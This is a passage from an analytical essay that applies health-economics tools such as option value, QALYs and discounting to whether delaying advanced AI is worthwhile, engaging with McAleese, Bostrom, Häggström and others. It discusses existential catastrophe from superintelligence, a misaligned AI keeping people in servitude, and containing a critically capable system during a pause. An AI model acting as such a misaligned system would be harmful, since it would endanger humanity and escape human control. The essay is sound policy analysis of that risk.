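Some specialists still want appraisal bodies to count option value. *The evolving value assessment of cancer therapies* reports that a panel on cancer drugs listed it among the benefits that assessments should consider, though perhaps only in words, without a number. That is a sensible compromise for drugs. Patients do have a chance of living to get the next treatment, but the evidence seldom supports a precise figure, and the price of that treatment cancels much of the effect on cost-effectiveness.

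### Safety research during a delay

Delaying an AI catastrophe while researchers look for a safeguard is more like holding back a tumour while they look for a cure than like any of the cases that NICE's weights cover. The case for AI is stronger in one respect, because many cancer patients die before the next drug arrives, but nearly everyone would survive a year's delay and could benefit from a safeguard. If the catastrophe occurred without the delay, nobody would be left to use one.

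In the standard example, people can expect 36.1 more years on average. A one-year delay that also lowers the risk to 9% raises this to 36.58, because 91% of the probability is now on living 40 years and 9% on living two. The gain of 0.48 has two sources. Moving a 10% risk back by a year gives 0.10. Lowering the risk by one percentage point then saves 1% of the 38 years that people would still lose, or 0.38. (Counting the lower risk first gives 0.39 for prevention and 0.09 for postponement, with the same total.)

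The drug formula gives the same answer. Suppose there is a 10% chance that researchers find a complete safeguard during the extra year. Each person gains 3.9 years on average with the safeguard and 0.1 years without it, so the expected gain is 0.1 × 3.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.48 years.

The delay is then worth about 12% as much as full prevention, compared with 2.6% for a pure postponement. Nearly four-fifths of its value comes from prevention, which needs no special rule for short extensions. Doubling the credit for the extra year itself would raise the total from 0.48 to 0.58, while doubling the effect of the research would raise it to 0.86. Discounting at NICE's usual rate increases the postponement's share of the value, but prevention is still worth more. The postponement stays at about 0.10, prevention falls to 0.20, and the total is 14% of full prevention.

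The objections to option value for drugs also apply here, but the later cost matters less because safety research is cheap compared with what a catastrophe would destroy. Double counting is a bigger problem. If the research works only when developers wait, the delay and the research produce the 0.38 together. A government that credits the full 0.38 to each would value the package at 0.86, although it is worth only 0.48.

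The choice of starting risk can lead to the same mistake. Some estimates of AI risk already assume that researchers will do much safety work before advanced AI arrives. Anyone who starts from such an estimate should credit a delay only with the safety work that the extra year adds.

### How much risk does a year of research remove?

AI safety has nothing comparable to the trial registers, approval rates and decades of survival data that forecasters of new drugs can consult, so any figure rests on judgment. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) estimated that superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than the best human minds in practically every field, would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe if built in 2022. He assumed that each year of alignment research would lower the risk by about one percentage point.

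He calls these numbers "very uncertain". He notes that a point a year means solving the problem in about fifty years, but this only restates the assumption. He chose a straight line because he could not tell how several influences would combine. Progress would slow after the easy discoveries are made, but more researchers and better knowledge of which AI techniques matter would speed it up.

The shape of that line matters in the standard example, where the risk starts at 10% instead of 50%. If a year of research removes one percentage point whatever the starting risk, the delay is worth 0.48. But removing one point from a 50% risk reduces it by a fiftieth. If a year instead removes a fiftieth of whatever risk is left, it lowers 10% to 9.8%. The delay is then worth only 0.18, and more than half of that comes from postponing the catastrophe.

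The disagreement over Amodei's proposal in 2026 is largely about how much a year of delay would lower the risk. Amodei claims that an extra year or two could greatly reduce it. If that means one year would halve the risk, the delay is worth 2.0 years per person, half as much as full prevention. If Lifland is right that making the risk very small would take many years, a single year might lower it by only a tenth of a percentage point. The table shows how many undiscounted years each person gains from a one-year delay for a range of outcomes.

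| Risk after the delay | Postponement | Change in risk | Total | Share of full prevention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 1.90 | 2.00 | 51% |
| 9% | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 12% |
| 9.8% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 5% |
| 9.9% | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 4% |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 2.6% |
| 10.26% | 0.10 | −0.10 | 0 | 0% |
| 11% | 0.10 | −0.38 | −0.28 | −7% |

An average rate may also be misleading if progress comes in jumps. If the safeguard needs three years of work, a one-year delay only postpones the catastrophe unless another delay follows. Similarly, ipilimumab had almost no option value for patients who had to wait two years for the next drug.

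### When the time is wasted or makes things worse

A year's delay doesn't make AI safer if developers spend the year on other things. The delay may also come too early to help much. McAleese points out that alignment research becomes more useful as superintelligence gets closer, because researchers can be more confident that they are studying the right kind of system. By that reasoning, a year's delay just before developers build the most dangerous systems is worth more than one much earlier.

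Waiting could also raise the risk. McAleese names war and a hardware overhang as possible causes. An overhang is computing power that builds up while developers hold back. When they resume, they can use it to build a much more powerful system in one step, with less chance to catch problems along the way. McAleese also argues that building a harmful superintelligence takes less work than building a safe one, which gives careless developers an advantage in a race. If only the careful developers slow down, the careless ones may take the lead.

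The extra year itself makes up for only small errors of this kind. Without discounting, a rise in the risk from 10% to 10.26% cancels the whole benefit of the postponement. Someone who thinks a delay is equally likely to lower the risk to 9% or raise it to 11% should value the delay at 0.10, the same as a pure postponement.

A delay also prolongs exposure to dangers unrelated to AI, which a safe superintelligence might have removed. McAleese argues that a delay lowers total risk only if it adds less risk from these other dangers than it removes from AI, which he estimates at about one percentage point a year. Natural disasters such as asteroid strikes add only about 0.0001 points a year. He is more worried about synthetic biology and other future technologies.

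## What if delaying AI also delays the cure?

The benefits of advanced AI might include cures for fatal diseases, and anyone who dies during a delay would miss them. The standard example leaves this out. In it, AI may kill everyone but cannot benefit anyone, so waiting does no harm. With today's death rate and a 10% risk of catastrophe, a pure postponement does more harm than good if successful AI would have given the people who die during the delay more than about 15 extra years of life each.

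### Surgery or Russian roulette

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the most detailed case for counting the harm of a delayed cure in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He rejects the common comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. Someone who refuses to play roulette stays safe, but as things are, about 170,000 people die every day and the rest of us will die within decades.

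He compares humanity instead to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a bypass operation. The operation could kill the patient at once, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health. Without it, the patient might live several more months, with a small but growing risk of death each day. Waiting for a more skilful surgeon may make sense, but the disease could kill the patient first.

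This case differs from that of a life-prolonging drug because AI is both the danger and the cure. Delaying AI is like postponing a risky operation, which spares the patient the risk for now but also makes them wait longer for the benefits.

Bostrom counts only people alive today. He assumes they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, as in the standard example. With superintelligence, he supposes medicine could keep everyone's risk of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live about 1,400 more years on average.

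If superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, launching it today gives each person (1 − x) × 1,400 more years on average. That is more than the 40 years they would have without it as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If AI added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

Nobody knows whether medicine could extend life to 1,400 years, so the 33% limit is more useful. It is still well above the 10% in the standard example.

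### What this does to a pure postponement

Bostrom's model gives people a constant 2.5% chance of dying in each year before AI arrives, which produces an average of 40 more years. Survivors of a one-year delay are therefore in the same position as they were at the start, with 40 years to expect without AI and the same gamble ahead of them. Never launching is an endless delay, and a one-year delay goes about 2.5% of the way towards it. The value of the one-year delay, in years per person, is

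0.0247 × (40 − (1 − x) × L),

where L is the number of years that people could expect after a successful launch. A pure postponement is therefore good only if never launching would be better than launching now. That means a risk above 97% if AI would extend life to 1,400 years, or above 33% if it would extend life to 60. Below those limits, each extra year of waiting leaves people worse off on average.

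The table applies this to a 10% risk. Full prevention here means making the launch safe without delaying it.

| Years left after successful AI | Value of a one-year postponement | Value of full prevention | Credit ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (no benefit) | 0.10 years | 4 years | 2.5% |
| 44.4 | 0 | 4.4 years | 0% |
| 60 | −0.35 years | 6 years | −6% |
| 1,400 | −30 years | 140 years | −22% |

The first row is almost the same as the standard example. But an AI that added four and a half years to the average life would be enough to cancel the value of the delay. No rule or argument for giving extra credit to short extensions changes the ratio this much.

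### How many people die during a delay

The model overestimates how many people would die during a short delay. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the world's population. The model's death rate of 2.5% a year would mean 205 million. A constant death rate gives the right average lifespan but puts too many deaths in the next few years. Most people alive today are young or middle-aged and will die decades from now.

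If 0.76% of people die during the year, the delay shortens life by an average of 8.5 years per person, instead of 30, in the case where AI extends life to 1,400 years. That loss is still very large, but it is much smaller if AI would add only 20 years to the life of everyone alive when it arrives. At a 10% risk, a one-year delay gives each person an average of 0.1 of a year, as in the standard example. The 0.76% who die while waiting each lose a 90% chance of 20 more years, which averages 0.14 of a year across the population. The net loss is then about two weeks per person, and the delay would break even if AI added about 15 years.

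This calculation leaves out improvements in quality of life, which would make delay worse. It also assumes that everyone gets the new treatments as soon as AI succeeds. Bostrom doubts that AI systems short of AGI would lower death rates quickly, because new medicines need long clinical trials and time to spread around the world. Superintelligence might shorten those steps, but he assumes that it would lower mortality at once. Even if the treatments took ten years to arrive, the limit of 97% would fall only to about 96%.

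### When it pays to wait for safer AI

Waiting becomes more attractive if researchers use the time to reduce the risk. Bostrom assumes that safety work removes a fixed share, g, of the remaining risk each year, and finds the launch date that gives people the most years on average. The best wait, in years, is

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)].

Here p is the risk if developers launched today, m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (0.025), m₁ is the rate afterwards (0.0007), and r is −ln(1 − g). If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch now.

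Suppose that safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, so that r is 0.105. Then (m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) is 5.37, and the two cases work out as follows:

- **Initial risk of 20%.** 5.37 × 0.2 is 1.07, whose logarithm is 0.071. Dividing by 0.105 gives a wait of about 0.7 years, or eight months.
- **Initial risk of 50%.** 5.37 × 0.5 is 2.68, whose logarithm is 0.987. Dividing by 0.105 gives about 9.4 years.

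In both cases the launch comes when the risk has fallen to 1/5.37, or 18.6%. Above that level, another year of safety work saves more life than people lose by dying before the launch, and below it the extra year saves less than they lose.

In the 50% case, about a fifth of the population dies during the wait. Even so, each person's chance of being alive after a successful launch rises from 50% to 64%. In the 20% case, the eight-month wait adds less than a year to a life expectancy of 1,120 years, so waiting makes little difference.

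The 10% risk in the standard example is already below 18.6%, so on these assumptions it is best to launch at once. A one-year delay would be worthwhile only if it cut the risk to below about 7.8%. A one-year delay that cut the risk to 9% was worth 0.48 of a year per person when AI brought no benefits, but in Bostrom's model each person loses about 16 years from the same delay.

This result depends heavily on the death rate. If 0.76% of people die during the year instead of 2.5%, the delay that cuts the risk to 9% gains each person about five years of life. The lower rate also lengthens the wait in the 20% case from eight months to 11 years. Eleven years is too long, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, but several years seems more reasonable than eight months. So even if AI offered 1,400 years of life, a slowdown of a year or two could benefit people alive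 today if it only cut the risk from 10% to 9%.

### Discounting, better lives and curvature

Bostrom then refines the model by discounting future years at 3%, assuming that life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, and making each extra year worth less to a person than the last, with the curvature of 0.26 discussed earlier. The waits in the table come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and assume that safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. The second column, which follows from the paper's formulas, shows the risk above which never launching is better than launching today.

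| Assumptions, each added to the last | Highest acceptable risk | Wait at 20% risk | Wait at 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 97% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years |
| Discounting at 3% | 44% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | 72% | None | 6.7 years |
| Curvature of 0.26 | 61% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting matters most because it removes most of the gain from a very long life. At 3%, 1,400 years count for 32.6 and 40 years count for 18.2. At NICE's standard rate of 3.5%, the highest acceptable risk would be about 40%. Someone who thinks AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone would therefore favour a pure postponement, even if success meant 1,400 years of life.

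A better life after launch favours launching sooner, but only up to a point. Even if life after a successful launch were infinitely good, people should still wait for safety work when the risk of catastrophe is above about 34%, because waiting improves their chance of reaching that life. When life after launch is sufficiently better than life before it, discounting also starts to favour an earlier launch, since an impatient person wants the better life sooner.

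Bostrom concludes that none of these changes overturns the basic result. That is fair for a risk of 10% or 20%, where the waits stay short or vanish, but less so for someone who puts the risk at 50%, for whom discounting alone turns a pure postponement from a loss into a gain. Bostrom writes in the paper that it is "clear" that people alive today would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon, but in the version he posted online he uses "plausible", which fits the evidence better.

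### A short pause, late in development

Like McAleese, Bostrom thinks safety work does more good late in development. He thinks the best time is after AGI becomes technically possible but before large-scale deployment, when researchers can use the system to help with their work. From that point he expects very rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns.

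Bostrom's formula shows why this favours a late pause. If the risk starts at 10% and safety work cuts it by 10% a year, people should not wait at all. If safety work cuts it by 50% a year, they should wait about 19 months, until the risk has fallen to 3.4%. If it cuts the risk by 90% a year, they should wait about a year, until the risk is 1%. In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to reach AGI sooner than developers otherwise would, then pause for months or a few years before deploying it.

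Testing the finished system makes waiting even more useful. Bostrom models a series of tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail, and finds that developers do better if they launch early after repeated passes and hold back after failures. Testing helps only if developers are willing to act on the results.

Amodei's proposal puts the extra time before AI reaches critical levels of capability. Bostrom's puts it after, which gives researchers better material to study but assumes that they can keep a critically capable system contained while they work on it. It also leaves little time if several companies reach that point together. He most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead over its rivals, but he estimates that the lead is currently only a few months. He suggests that if American and Chinese projects were level, they might agree to suspend large training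 runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres are idle.

Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could backfire. If it came too early, people might think it had been pointless and refuse a later one. It could also move the work to less careful countries or into military programmes, or become a permanent ban. The model includes none of these harms, which would come on top of the missed benefits.

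### The old and the young

If we simply count life-years, delay is worth more to old people than to young ones, relative to prevention. The possibility of a cure for ageing reverses this, because a 75-year-old with 12 years left is much more likely than a child to die before the cure arrives. If safety work removes 10% of the risk each year, Bostrom's formula implies that the 75-year-old should accept a launch once the risk falls to 44%, while a child with 70 years left should wait until it falls to 11%.

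Bostrom infers that people who are old, ill, poor or unhappy should generally want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. If a government gives priority to the worse off, the best launch date is therefore earlier. A severity weight, which favoured neither delay nor prevention in the standard example, now counts against delay.

The fair innings argument instead supports delay, since the young have the most to lose from a catastrophe. Bostrom discusses a version in which years after about 70 add little to a person's life, and accepts that it would justify much longer waits. He rejects it because he thinks it confuses age with the ill health and loneliness that often come with old age. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

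### What people want besides years of life

Many people would refuse this gamble even if it raised their life expectancy. Olle Häggström makes this objection in a published response, *Full speed ahead!*, where he suggests asking an average person what risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000. He expects most people would find even a 1% risk absurd.

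The diminishing value of extra years is not enough to explain such answers. The curvature would have to be about 0.94, far above the 0.26 that Bostrom uses, for someone with 40 years left to refuse a 20% risk in return for 1,400 years. People who refuse must either doubt that they would get the extra years or care about something that QALYs don't measure.

Bostrom accepts that an old person might prefer a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, but replies that young people might prefer an earlier one for the sake of their parents and grandparents. He thinks the two roughly cancel. This may be right about relatives who are alive today, but it does not cover the wish for humanity to continue after them. Häggström, who cares about future generations, points out that Bostrom emphasised them in earlier work but leaves them out here.

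The model also treats death as the worst thing AI could do, but a hostile AI, or a group of people who controlled a powerful one, might keep others alive in misery or servitude. Bostrom notes that a misaligned AI might not kill everyone, and takes this as a reason to tolerate a higher risk of misalignment, which follows only if the survivors would have lives worth living.

We can include both omissions in the go/no-go condition by counting a catastrophe as worse than the loss of all future years. If it is as bad for a person as 1,400 good years would be good, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 49%. In the modest case, if it is as bad as 60 good years would be good, the limit falls from 33% to 17%. Launching at a 10% risk would still pass both tests, but by much smaller margins, and anyone who cared more about humanity's survival than about their own life would reject it.

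The averaging is open to objection. Bostrom says the risk in his formula can also stand for the expected share of the population the launch would kill. The formula would then approve a launch that was certain to kill 97% of people and gave the other 3% another 1,400 years, because people would live another 42 years on average. Almost nobody would accept that, though people might feel differently about a gamble in which everybody lives or dies together.

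Häggström also objects that nobody has asked the people concerned. A surgeon needs the patient's agreement, and the patient takes the risk for themselves, while an AI developer would be taking a risk for everyone on Earth. He accepts that requiring every person's consent would amount to a ban, but thinks developers need the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent. The lack of consent is the most serious weakness in the surgery comparison, because nobody has the right to take a gamble for others just because it is good for the average person.

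Häggström accuses Bostrom of making his conclusions easy to disown, since Bostrom can always say that he was only working out what one moral view implies. Bostrom does say that his analysis supports no particular policy by itself and that a full answer would need factors he leaves out. In reply to critics, he has added that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, though it may be part of a better view. But he states the surgery comparison without these qualifications, and a policymaker could easily remember the comparison and forget the assumptions.

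Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised at how easily humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few percent, and found that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even more risk. Both this result and Bostrom's suggest that people who care only about themselves have less reason to wait than people who care about humanity's future.

### Longer lives without superintelligence

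How much a delay would harm people also depends on what medicine could achieve without superintelligence. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left and that this will not improve. He accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments would change his answer considerably, even if they were only on the way. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, he says, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching AGI. That wait would then carry a smaller risk of death than a ten-year wait does today.

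If other medical progress raised average remaining life from 40 years to 200, and safety work removed 10% of the remaining risk each year, his formula implies that the best time to launch would be when the risk had fallen to about 4% instead of 18.6%. Starting from a 20% risk, that means waiting 15 or 16 years instead of eight months.

Bostrom does not estimate how likely such progress is. He says only that it is more plausible if AGI is still several decades away, and tests what would happen if it came. This omission matters because AI systems less capable than AGI might help discover the treatments, and a slowdown that applied only to the most dangerous systems could let that research continue. The fewer of AI's benefits a delay holds back, the closer it comes to the pure postponement in the standard example, which gives up none of them.

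### An asteroid and five more years

Supporters of a pause sometimes argue that five more years would be worth having even if the pause did nothing else. If everyone would otherwise die in ten years, a five-year delay gives them 50% more time. Critics reply that this reasoning suits an asteroid better than AI. Any delay of an asteroid impact is good because the asteroid brings no benefits, whereas AI might also cure diseases and slow ageing, and a delay would mean that some people die before it does.

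The 50% figure assumes that death is certain. For people with 40 years left and a 10% chance of catastrophe in ten years, a five-year delay raises their average remaining life from 37 years to 37.5. Across 8.2 billion people, that is 4.1 billion years of life. At today's rate, about 310 million people would die during those five years. If each of them had a 90% chance of 15 more years from successful AI, together they would lose about 4.2 billion years, slightly more than the 4.1 billion gained from the delay.

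The case for delay strengthens quickly as the risk rises. If the chance of catastrophe is 70%, the delay gives each person 3.5 years on average, and the people who die while waiting lose only a 30% chance of the benefits. For the delay to be a mistake, those benefits would have to include about 300 extra years of life for each of them. If the risk is 100%, there are no benefits to lose, as in the asteroid case.

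Much of the disagreement about a delay that does not reduce the risk therefore comes from different beliefs about how large the risk is and how good the cure would be. Someone who expects AI to cause a disaster and at best to produce somewhat better medicine should want the five-year delay. But someone who puts the risk at 10% and expects AI to end ageing should not want it, unless the delay also makes AI safer or they care about more than the lives of people alive today.
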